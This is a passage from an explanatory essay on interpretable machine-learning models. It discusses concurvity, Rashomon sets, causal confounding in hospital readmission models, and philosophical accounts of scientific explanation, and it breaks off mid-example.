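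Purification can prevent serious misreadings. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until it was purified. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test result involved in many interactions. The algorithm that fitted this model was designed to fit single-input curves before interactions, but that precaution did not fully remove the need for purification.

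Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale. The product of two inputs is an interaction, but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which has no interaction. The readmission model adds effects on the log scale, so someone who compared differences in the hazard would find interactions that are not in the list of coefficients.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing interaction terms with several curves for the same input. In a model of bike rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. Across 24 datasets, such models never did worse than plain additive models, and 25 volunteers answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps of interactions. But how the model presents an interaction is still partly a choice. When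 two inputs interact, either could have curves that depend on the other. One set is enough, so the algorithm keeps the set that better reproduces a black-box model trained beforehand.

### Curves that can stand in for one another

Curves for single inputs can also be interchangeable if the inputs are related. This is called concurvity, and it extends multicollinearity from straight lines to curves. It occurs when some curve of one input nearly equals a sum of curves of the others:

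h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃) + …

Adding any multiple of h₁ to a model's curve for x₁ and subtracting the same multiple of h₂, h₃ and so on from the other curves then has almost no effect on its predictions for the data. For example, if x₂ is always close to the square of x₁, a straight line for x₂ gives almost the same values as a parabola for x₁. Checks for multicollinearity can miss this, because an input spread evenly around zero has no linear correlation with its own square.

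Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrate the problem with simulated data in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, and input 5 is roughly the square of input 3. An additive model with the correct inputs had a typical test error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 when input 3 replaced input 5. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy barely distinguished the two models.

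These models are different functions, unlike versions A, B and C of the risk score. Their predictions would differ for a case in which input 5 was far from the square of input 3. More data of the same kind would contain few such cases, so an experiment that varied the two inputs independently would be a much better test.

One proposed remedy penalises models whose curves are correlated. If two inputs are identical, this penalty leads the model to use one and ignore the other, which is as arbitrary as ridge regression's even split. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty reduced the linear correlation between two curves, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving experts several models to choose from.

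### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman named the wider problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four accounts of a murder conflict. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and get "different pictures of nature's mechanism". D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, considers this a central challenge for anyone who wants machine learning to meet the standards of traditional statistics. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites a broader definition of the effect, which adds the condition that no evidence favours one account over the others.

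The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define it as

R = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε

Here F is a class of models, such as all linear regressions on certain inputs, and L is a model's error on the data, often with a penalty for complexity. The margin ε is how much extra error someone will accept.

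For least squares with standardised quantities, an input's weight can differ from its best value by up to √(ε × variance inflation factor) without leaving the set. In the blood pressure example, the best model explained 28% of the variance and gave the left arm a weight of −0.74. If we also accept models that explain as little as 26%, ε is 0.02. The variance inflation factor is about 50, so the weight can be anything from about −1.74 to 0.26. This range reflects how much accuracy we are willing to give up, so unlike a margin of error, it stays wide however many patients we add.

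### How much good models rely on an input

To compare models of different kinds, researchers often measure *model reliance*. They shuffle one input's values among the cases, so that the input no longer carries information, and see how much the model's error grows. A reliance of 1.00 means shuffling made no difference, and 1.23 means it increased the error by 23%. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition.

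| Model | AUROC | Reliance on external risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The AUROCs varied by about 0.025 between test portions, so these models perform about equally well. The logistic regression and the additive model are both readable, but the logistic regression relies mainly on how much of their credit limit people use, and the additive model does not rely on it at all. Someone who read only one of them could describe that model exactly and still be wrong about what lenders need to know.

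Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting *model class reliance*, the lowest and highest reliance on an input across the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above "no reliance", every good model in the class relies heavily on that input. Breiman had suggested combining many good models into one, but Fisher and colleagues point out that there may also be many equally good combinations.

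The range of reliance on an input can vary widely between resamples of the same data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues drew 500 resamples from a benchmark dataset with 124 cases. The Rashomon set contained ten models for some resamples and more than ten thousand for others. For one input, reliance (where 0 means none) ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good models could do without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so every good model relied on it.

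Their solution, the Rashomon importance distribution, takes the share of good models in each resample that rely on the input by at most some value k, then averages these shares. If the share is 50% in a resample with ten good models and 90% in one with ten thousand, the average is 70%, because each resample counts equally. Repeating this for every k gives a distribution that shows the typical reliance and how much it varies.

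The method's estimate is guaranteed to approach an input's true importance, provided that models nearly as accurate as the true process also give the input nearly the same importance. Two identical inputs would violate this assumption, because a model could use the wrong one without losing accuracy. The team applied the method to human immune cells and found that the gene LINC00486, which nobody had studied in connection with HIV, helped to predict the amount of virus. This finding is a reason to study the gene in the laboratory, but it is not yet evidence that the gene affects the virus.

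### Additive models that disagree about race

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for fitting generalized additive models (GAMs) on ten datasets. The four best algorithms had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but the curves they fitted often disagreed.

On the Broward County reoffending data, a sparse tree-based model, designed to use few inputs, showed almost no effect of race, while a model made of smooth curves (splines) showed a strong effect. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.745 and 0.743. The sparse model's result is poor evidence that the data contain no racial pattern, because a model can get much of the same information from inputs correlated with race. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Compared with a similar model that used more inputs, the sparse model's error was 0.5% higher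 overall but 6% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them.

Each algorithm tends to fit the kinds of curves it was designed to produce. Chang, Tan and colleagues tested this by replacing the real outcomes with outcomes generated from known curves. Each algorithm generally recovered the curves best when it had produced them itself. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, tree-based models showed jumps near 175 and 225. In the real data, the team had attributed dips near those values to doctors starting more aggressive treatment. That explanation may be correct, but the simulation makes the dips weaker evidence for it.

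Knowing how the data arose can settle some disagreements between models. On a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen, some models showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and the people who prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop was real in the data, but it came from these filled-in values, not from lung function. The spline model smoothed out the drop and still had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the models that showed it.

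### Ten thousand gene models

Changing a single setting of one algorithm can also change the explanation. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and tried 100 strengths of a ridge-type penalty for each split. Such a regression has only one best solution for given data and a given penalty strength, so models from the same split differed only because of the penalty strength.

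Average accuracy was 98.4%, and models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But when Bensmail ranked the genes using LIME, a post hoc method that perturbs the inputs, the rankings differed between strong and weak penalties. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 divisions under strong penalties and 87 under weak ones.

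Biologists often average explanations over many models and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice, once with a range of penalties centred on strong values and once with one centred on weak values. Bensmail then set aside 25 genes that ranked highly throughout. The two top-ten shortlists shared only 2.4 genes on average, although accuracy differed by just 0.06 points. When the range covered both kinds of penalty, 43 of the 50 researchers got a list that mixed the two sets of genes more fully than any model they had averaged. The averaged list therefore lost the main advantage of a regression, because it no longer described any model the researcher had tested.

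The models may not have been equally accurate. Bensmail counts models as equivalent if they are within one percentage point of each other, but the average error rate was only 1.6%. The gap of 0.21 points between strong and weak penalties is about an eighth of all errors, and strong penalties did better in 96 of the 100 divisions. Some outside evidence also favours the strong-penalty models. Of the 12 genes most typical of them, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at a majority of 30 collection sites, compared with five of the 12 most typical of weak penalties. The differences between the shortlists are harder to dismiss, because they were large despite a much smaller gap in accuracy.

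Correlation between genes may explain much of the result. When Bensmail combined the genes into uncorrelated components, the distinct groups of explanations disappeared. The two groups of models also did not indicate different biological pathways. The study therefore shows that an arbitrary setting can determine which genes a researcher reports, but not that the models reflect different biology.

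Bensmail also reconstructed a published study that predicted tumours' resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes in 915 samples. Across 20 refits on different resamples, any two models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. No gene on the averaged list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Explaining every model on the same patients did not improve the agreement. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, so this is evidence of instability more than of disagreement between equally accurate models.

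### Inputs that nobody recorded

A Rashomon set contains only models that use the recorded inputs. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cases where an important variable was not recorded. Suppose a loan dataset leaves out income. Within each income level, some function of the recorded inputs describes the risk of default. If each of these functions would also predict reasonably well for borrowers as a whole, they all belong to a Rashomon set with a large enough margin. The lowest and highest reliance on an input in that larger set, widened to allow for sampling error and differences between income groups, then bound the input's true importance.

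The researchers tested the bounds on four datasets, which covered reoffending, student dropout, loans and wine. They split each dataset in two, generated the outcomes in each half from a different small decision tree, and hid which half each case came from. The bounds contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials. But the researchers gave the method the correct margin and the correct allowance for group differences. In real research, analysts don't know these values and have to guess them or report results for a range.

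In the FICO data, every near-optimal small decision tree relied on the external risk score, and the best tree was 71% accurate. When trees with 68% accuracy also counted as near-optimal, at least one did not use the score. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues conclude that other information could easily replace it, but the bounds show only that such information could exist. The finding that every near-optimal tree relied on the score also applies only to small trees. The two-layer additive model in the table above barely used the score and had the highest AUROC.

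### Letting experts choose

One response to these results is to distrust any explanation drawn from a single model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues agree that an input one model relies on heavily may be unimportant in other good models, but they see this variety among models mainly as an opportunity.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give a mathematical basis for Rudin's claim that a large collection of good models, called a Rashomon set, probably includes a readable one. Suppose that every complex model is within a certain distance of some simple model. If the Rashomon set has room for ten non-overlapping balls with that distance as their radius, each ball contains a simple model, so the set includes at least ten. A larger set therefore guarantees more simple models. The argument depends on the assumption about distance, but the FICO data fit it well. A tree with seven end points, which works entirely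 through interactions, and an additive model with 11 inputs and no interactions were both about 72% accurate, similar to the black boxes. The researchers also cite proofs that noisy outcomes lead to larger Rashomon sets in specific cases, and courts, hospitals and lenders all deal with noisy outcomes.

An expert who finds a fault in a model usually has to ask an analyst for a new one, wait, and then perhaps find another fault. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues call this the *interaction bottleneck*. If an algorithm lists all the good models in advance, the expert can search them directly for, say, a model in which predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. One program displays the 1,365 best small trees for the reoffending data. Such algorithms exist for small trees, sparse additive models and scoring systems, and usually take minutes. It is much less clear how anyone would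 search the alternatives to a model as large as the one for readmissions, which has 62,860 coefficients.

This argument is strong if the aim is a model for making decisions, because choosing the easiest model to check from several that predict equally well doesn't reduce accuracy. It is weaker if the aim is to learn about the world. When experts pick a model because it matches what they already believe, the match is no longer evidence for the belief. Two experts who disagreed about race and reoffending could each find an accurate additive model to support their view, and a company could pick whichever model made it look fairest. The chosen model counts as evidence only if it passes a test that wasn't used to choose it, such as predicting new cases on which the rejected models disagree with it.

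## From coefficients to causes

A model can predict new cases well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted on it. The readmission model was accurate for patients whom hospitals had placed in the usual way. But a doctor choosing a placement needs to know whether a nursing facility would make this patient less likely to be readmitted than going home would.

### Leaving out a cause or including a consequence

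Suppose that placement makes no difference. Frail patients return within 30 days 30% of the time, and other patients 10% of the time, wherever they go. If 80% of the patients sent to nursing facilities are frail, but only 20% of those sent home, the return rates are

nursing facility: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

home: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

A regression on placement alone would give nursing facilities a coefficient of 12 percentage points. This is confounding, because frailty influences both placement and outcome. Adding frailty to the model would reduce the coefficient to zero. If nobody recorded frailty, a reader could not tell from the remaining coefficients that anything was missing.

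Published estimates for placement even differ in sign. *Hospitalization and readmission after single-level fall* reports that American patients sent to a skilled nursing facility after a fall had 39% higher odds of readmission than those sent home. In *The relationship between discharge destination and rehospitalization in Chinese patients*, heart failure patients discharged to a healthcare facility had 1.53 times the hazard of readmission within 28 days, after adjustment for other factors. But Penn LDI's *Patient Outcomes After Hospital Discharge to Home with Home Health Care*, which summarises a study of 17 million Medicare stays, reports that readmission was 5.6 percentage points higher among patients who went home with professional care than among similar patients who went to nursing facilities. The studies cover different patients and alternatives, so they don't strictly contradict one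 another. But a reader who saw only one of these estimates and took it as a causal effect could conclude either that nursing facilities harm patients or that they protect them, depending on the study.

A model can also include variables it should leave out. If nursing facilities prevent falls, a model that includes falls after discharge compares patients with equal numbers of falls, and so leaves out that benefit. The same problem may affect the test-score formula, whose schooling coefficient fell from 12 to 6 once the model included the mother's IQ. The data fit two explanations equally well. If a higher IQ helps girls to finish high school, IQ is a confounder and 6 is closer to the effect of schooling. If finishing high school raises IQ, then IQ is part of how schooling works, and 12 is closer to the full effect.

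### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all the coefficients in such a table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over ten years:

log odds of stroke = baseline + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

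They assume that age influences smoking, that age and smoking both influence the chance of HIV infection, and that all three influence the risk of stroke. Under these assumptions, β₁ is the total effect of HIV because the model includes both confounders. But β₂ leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and β₃ leaves out any effect age has through smoking and HIV. A reader who ranked the three coefficients would be comparing a total effect with two partial ones.

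Now suppose that something unrecorded, such as stress, influences both smoking and strokes. The estimate for HIV is still correct, because stress is linked to infection only through smoking, which the model includes. The estimate for smoking is now confounded. The estimate for age is wrong too. If older people smoke more, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have started because of stress, so comparing young and old people who smoke equally means comparing people under different amounts of stress. Statisticians call smoking a collider here, because age and stress both influence it, and adjusting for a collider links causes that were unrelated. The researchers can't drop smoking from the model, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

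Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the main effect, or fitting a separate model for each cause. Under their first set of assumptions, the model for smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would include age alone. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting in a causal study. By that standard, nearly all of the readmission model's 62,860 coefficients are useful only for prediction. Chang and colleagues claim a causal meaning only for the placement terms, but they call the other inputs "risk factors", which many readers will take to mean causes.

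The size of the error varies. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* uses records of almost three million Californian births to estimate how preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, affects the risk of preterm birth. The researchers then fitted separate models for the other inputs. The estimate for a previous preterm birth rose by 10%, and the risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% after adjustment for drug abuse. The estimate for the mother's education hardly changed. Readers could not tell from the original table which estimates to trust.

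Readable models make it easy to mistake coefficients for causal effects because they put a number beside every input. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) warns that users may take the coefficients of its own transparent method as causal evidence. Post hoc explanations have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal interpretations of these explanations in published papers and argues that no standard method supports them without strong extra assumptions. Westreich and Greenland add that wanting a simple table can discourage researchers from using flexible curves, which may fit better but have no simple coefficients.

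### A useless treatment that seems to work

Selection can also create an apparent effect. Xia and colleagues studied services that patients receive after leaving hospital, such as office visits and case management. A patient can receive a service on day 7 only if they have stayed out of hospital until then, so the people who get it have already got through the riskiest week.

In their example, 17% of patients return within 30 days and 7% within the first seven, and a service given on day 7 does nothing. Of 1,000 patients, 70 return too early to receive it. Of the other 930, 100 return later, so the rate among patients who could receive the service is

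(0.17 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.10 / 0.93 ≈ 11%

The service seems to have cut readmissions from 17% to 11%. (The general formula that Xia and colleagues print omits the division by 0.93, and would give 10% here.)

Comparing patients with and without the service exaggerates the benefit further. If half of the 930 receive it, 50 of those 465 return, or 11%. The comparison group includes the other 465 and the 70 who returned early, so 120 of 535 return, or 22%. A logistic regression with the service as its only input would give it a coefficient of about −0.88, meaning that the predicted odds of returning are less than half as high for patients who receive the service. The coefficient describes the model exactly, but the service has no effect on whether patients return.

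Xia and colleagues removed this phantom effect by changing the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Fitting a model means looking for coefficients that make the likelihood high. In their version, a treatment can affect only what happens after it. For a patient treated on day τ, the probability density of returning at time T is

before τ: f(T)

from τ onwards: S(τ) × g(T − τ)

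Here f is the density for untreated patients, S(τ) is the share of patients still out of hospital at τ, and g is the density of the remaining wait after treatment. If the treatment does nothing, g(T − τ) equals f(T)/S(τ), so the second line also reduces to f(T) and the treatment has no apparent effect.

In the fitted model, this becomes a term that switches on when the patient receives the service:

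log hazard on day t = baseline + γ × (1 after the service, 0 before) + adjustment for who receives it

In the example, the 70 early returns now count towards everyone's risk in the first week. From day 7, the model compares two groups of 465 patients who were still out of hospital, one that received the service and one that did not. Fifty patients return in each group, so γ is zero.

Some of the phantom effect could remain, because the model treats risk as constant within the first week. If the real risk falls from day to day, a patient who receives a service on day 4 has all their treated days in the safer part of the week, and the model attributes the lower risk to the service. The new likelihood also doesn't correct for confounding. For example, patients who attend an office visit have to be well enough to travel. Xia and colleagues address this by using the records to predict how often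 each patient would receive each service, and adding the prediction to the model. Their conclusion that case management has one of the largest effects therefore depends on how well the records capture why patients get it.

Xia and colleagues write that their model's explanation provides "legitimate scientific insights". But they found the survivors' bias by thinking about how the data arose, not by reading coefficients. They list earlier studies that missed the bias, including one that used an ordinary survival regression. They also describe a British study that avoided it by treating the attempt to contact a patient as the intervention. Staff decided at discharge whether to try, before the patient could have returned.

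### Modelling who is sent where

Hospitals also choose a placement at discharge, so survivors' bias of this kind does not affect the placement coefficients in the readmission study. But confounding does affect them, because doctors consider a patient's health when choosing a placement. Chang and colleagues therefore fitted a second regression to predict each patient's chance of going to each of six levels of care, from home to another inpatient facility. They included those predicted chances in the readmission model alongside the actual placement.

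The method compares patients who were equally likely to go to a nursing facility. Suppose two patients each had a 40% chance, and one went while the other went home. If the records contain everything that influences both placement and risk, then something that does not otherwise affect risk, such as whether a bed was free, determined where each patient went. Comparing the outcomes of many such patients then shows the effect of the placement.

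That condition is no unmeasured confounding. Chang and colleagues name "unobserved confounding" as the difficulty, but their second regression can adjust only for what the records contain. A doctor may notice that a patient cannot manage stairs or has a daughter living next door, and billing records may show neither. The method also requires that patients in every group have a real chance of each placement and that both regressions have roughly the right form.

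Chang and colleagues also constrained the placement effects in advance, so that more intensive care could lower the hazard or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. (They attach the constraint to a symbol used elsewhere for the second regression, but describe its purpose as making the placement effects monotone.) This may be a reasonable use of medical knowledge, and readers can see it and object. But it ruled out any estimate in which nursing facilities increase returns, as the studies of falls and heart failure might suggest. Only the sizes of the effects are therefore findings, because their direction was assumed. The constraint may also exaggerate the average benefit, since it cuts off chance errors towards harm at zero but does not limit errors towards benefit.

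### Eye disease, pregnancy and burns

According to the model, nursing facilities reduce the first-week hazard most for patients with complications who were hospitalized for eye disease, pregnancy and childbirth, or burns. The article gives no medical reason for this, though one could be that burn patients need skilled staff to change their dressings. But the largest of many estimates tend to have large errors. The pregnancy group is also probably small, since most Medicare patients are past childbearing age.

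A useful first step would be to count how many patients in each group went to each placement and how many returned. Refitting the model without the sign constraint, and on later Medicare records, would show whether the pattern is stable. Accuracy on the 2012 stays doesn't help, because the version without placement terms predicted equally well. None of these checks would rule out unmeasured confounding. Ruling it out requires differences in placement unrelated to patients' health, ideally from a randomised trial.

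Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, used such differences created by a payment rule. Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days in a nursing facility, after which most patients owe more than $150 a day. People who used some of their free days in an earlier stay reach the limit sooner and tend to leave sooner, for financial reasons. Across 291,134 stays, leaving one day earlier raised readmission within 30 days of hospital discharge by 1.5 percentage points. The method still assumes that, after adjustment, the number of days already used is unrelated to hidden illness. The study also covers only how long patients stay, not whether they should go at all. A study of a similar rule that affected where burns patients went would support the burns result much better than another reading of the coefficients.

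Swedish data show that the choice of outcome matters too. In *Estimating the impact of discharge to nursing home on readmission and mortality*, Kristiansson, Linder and colleagues (2026) designed their analysis to imitate a randomised trial. They matched 36,111 discharges to nursing homes with as many discharges to home care, pairing patients with similar predicted chances of going to a nursing home. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favours nursing homes.

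| Time since discharge | Readmission | Death | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 30 days | 0.77 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 90 days | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.05 |

The American readmission model treats readmission and death as one event, so it could not show that one fell while the other rose. Kristiansson and colleagues suggest that nursing homes may care for dying patients without sending them to hospital, or may leave some patients' medical needs unmet. Unmeasured confounding could also explain the difference, because the Swedish registers do not directly measure frailty, cognition, everyday functioning or help from family.

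We can calculate how much hidden frailty it would take to produce the 30-day result for deaths. Suppose frail patients die at three times the rate of others, and that half of the nursing-home patients are frail but only a quarter of the matched home-care patients. If nursing homes have no effect, the ratio of death rates is still

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 2 / 1.5 = 1.33

This is almost exactly the observed 1.32. Such a large gap in frailty may be unlikely, since the matched groups were very similar on everything recorded, but a doctor who knows these patients can judge whether it is plausible.

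The Swedish team predicted placement with boosted trees, a black-box model. When they tried a penalised regression instead, it predicted placement less well and left the matched groups considerably less alike, although the final results were similar. The causal estimate therefore did not require an interpretable model of placement.

### Combining readable models with a causal graph

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) combines interpretable models with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The method fits a separate model for each variable that has causes in the graph, using only its direct causes as inputs, rather than fitting one model with every input. To answer a what-if question, it changes one variable and follows the arrows to calculate how the variables it affects would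 change.

Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory, where energy use depends on batch size and productivity. The number of workers is correlated with energy use because of batch size, but does not affect it. One of the readable methods, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that fits the data. Without the graph, it chose a formula containing productivity and the number of workers, and left out batch size. The test then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units:

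| Model | Causal graph | Error on ordinary cases | Error on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | No | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Symbolic regression | Yes | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Additive model | No | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Boosted trees | No | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| Boosted trees | Yes | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The short formula was easy to read and almost perfectly accurate on ordinary cases, but it could not predict the effect of changing a variable it did not contain. Boosted trees with the causal graph predicted that effect far better than either readable model without the graph, so causal knowledge mattered more here than readability.

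The benefit was much smaller on four benchmark datasets. The graph reduced the additive model's what-if error only from 112% to 105%, so its errors were still larger than the quantities it was predicting. Zapata Gonzalez gave the causal models the true graph in every experiment and did not test how they perform with a wrong one. In practice, people must build the graph from expert knowledge or infer it from data, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can fully verify it.

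Drawing the graph still helps critics, because every arrow, and every missing arrow, is an assumption they can dispute. Data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong because, as *Reflection on modern methods* explains, a causal graph implies that certain variables are statistically independent, which researchers can check. The factory graph, for example, implies that among batches of the same size and productivity, the number of workers is unrelated to energy use. If the data showed that they were related, the graph would need revising.

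Passing such a check does not prove that the graph is right, and some graphs have no implications that can be checked against the data. In the test-score example, one analyst might draw an arrow from the mother's IQ to her schooling, and another might draw it the other way. If IQ and schooling both affect the child's score directly, neither graph implies any independence among the three variables, so the analysts cannot use these data to choose between them. An expert can see which arrow an analyst drew and disagree with it, but finding the effect of schooling would take outside evidence, such as results from a programme that helped randomly chosen girls to finish high school and later tested their children.

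## When a fitted model explains a phenomenon

Even with a well-supported causal graph, a regression might explain why patients return to hospital or might only describe the pattern of their returns, depending on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, but most assume that a claim can be true and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species accurately without explaining why it looks that way. A fitted coefficient could also describe a pattern accurately without explaining it.

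### Five accounts and one coefficient

In the readmission model, patients who stayed less than a day have about 2.6 times the first-week hazard of readmission of those in the next length-of-stay band, if their other inputs match. A patient might go home after a few hours and be back in hospital on day four. Even if the estimate is accurate, the coefficient helps to explain that return only on some accounts of explanation.

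Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that to explain an event is to derive it from true premises that include a law of nature. For example, one can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and Mars's current position and velocity. Hempel required a law because some true generalisations are accidents. Even if every member of the 1964 Greensbury School Board was bald, that does not explain why any one of them was. The short-stay coefficient is probably less accidental, but it describes American Medicare patients in a few years, and it might change if hospitals began admitting different people for short stays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether such limited regularities are laws, and whether they can explain anything if they are not.

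Hempel also accepted explanations from statistical laws, provided that the laws make the event highly probable. For example, the high chance of recovering from a streptococcus infection when treated with penicillin can explain why a patient recovered. In the earlier examples, a short stay raised a high-risk patient's first-week risk from 30% to 60%, but a low-risk patient's only from 0.7% to 1.8%. Under Hempel's rule, the short stay could therefore help to explain only the high-risk patient's return, which is odd because it multiplies the hazard equally for both patients.

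Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance account drops the requirement of high probability. A factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability within a group:

P(return | short stay, group) ≠ P(return | group)

The short stay now counts for both patients. But the explanation must also divide patients into groups within which no other factor is relevant, including factors nobody recorded. In the earlier example of frailty and nursing facilities, placement stopped being relevant once we took frailty into account. A regression can match patients only on its inputs, so its coefficients meet Salmon's condition only if those inputs include every relevant factor.

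James Woodward's interventionist account requires an explanation to cite a relationship that someone could in principle use to change the outcome. The coefficient for length of stay would have to describe how a patient's risk would change if the hospital kept that patient another day and altered nothing else that affects the risk. Such a relationship can hold for some patients and not others, so the account suits medicine better than a search for universal laws does.

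An account of this kind allows an improbable event to have an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes a cat that dies because a radioactive source happens to decay. Introducing the source helps to explain the death if the cat would otherwise have lived. That condition is hard to check for a single patient. Suppose that the coefficient is entirely causal, and that a longer stay never causes a return that a short one would have avoided. Among the low-risk patients, 0.7 of every 1.8 returns would then have happened anyway, and the model could not show which ones.

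Other philosophers think that an explanation should describe a mechanism, meaning the parts and steps that produce the outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Likewise, a trial of longer stays could confirm the coefficient without showing why longer stays help. They might help because staff notice an infection or correct the dose of a new medicine. One clue is that the effect of a short stay in the model disappears after the first week, which fits a missed infection better than a lasting problem such as poverty.

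In Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's unification account, good explanations derive many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A model with 62,860 separate coefficients is far from this ideal. The short-stay coefficient would come closer if it followed from a general principle about how long complications take to appear, and that principle also predicted returns after surgery and childbirth.

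### An accurate model with a faithful explanation

Scientists often train a black box, check that it predicts well, explain it with a post hoc method, and treat the result as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin examine this practice in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model. They argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show that the model's structure matches the phenomenon's structure (its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation), because neither check compares the two structures.

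Neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the networks could use the markers to tell them apart. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half. The post hoc explanations had correctly shown that the networks used the markers, but only someone who knew about X-rays could tell that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

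Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but some false clues would pass that test. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach. A model that detects posture and one that detects lung damage would then make identical predictions, however many images they collected. A single sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to find or create that case deliberately, and to do that they would already need to know that posture and disease are different.

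Finally, Oh and Jin imagine two models that match the phenomenon on every possible input. One works internally as the phenomenon does, and the other reaches the same outputs by a different process. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who had the first model would have true beliefs about the phenomenon's structure, but only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported the second.

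### When the explanation is the model itself

A regression model's explanation is its own formula, so the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model. This removes one of the two steps in this argument, but we still need to show that the formula describes the world.

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) analyses why linear models are easy to grasp. The reasons include their readable coefficients and, for models with two inputs, the ability to picture the whole model as a flat sheet. These reasons concern only the function, and Räz explicitly sets aside whether it captures anything in the world. Räz treats the sensitivity of linear models to the choice of inputs as part of that separate problem.

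Each of Oh and Jin's cases has a counterpart among transparent models. If a regression used the X-ray markers, anyone could see their coefficient, which is an advantage, but recognizing that using them was a mistake would take the same knowledge of X-rays. The counterpart of the model that detects posture is the short factory formula in the previous section, which was accurate until someone changed the batch size.

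For the perfect match, imagine a drug that lowers blood pressure by three points per milligram at every dose:

change in pressure = −3 × dose

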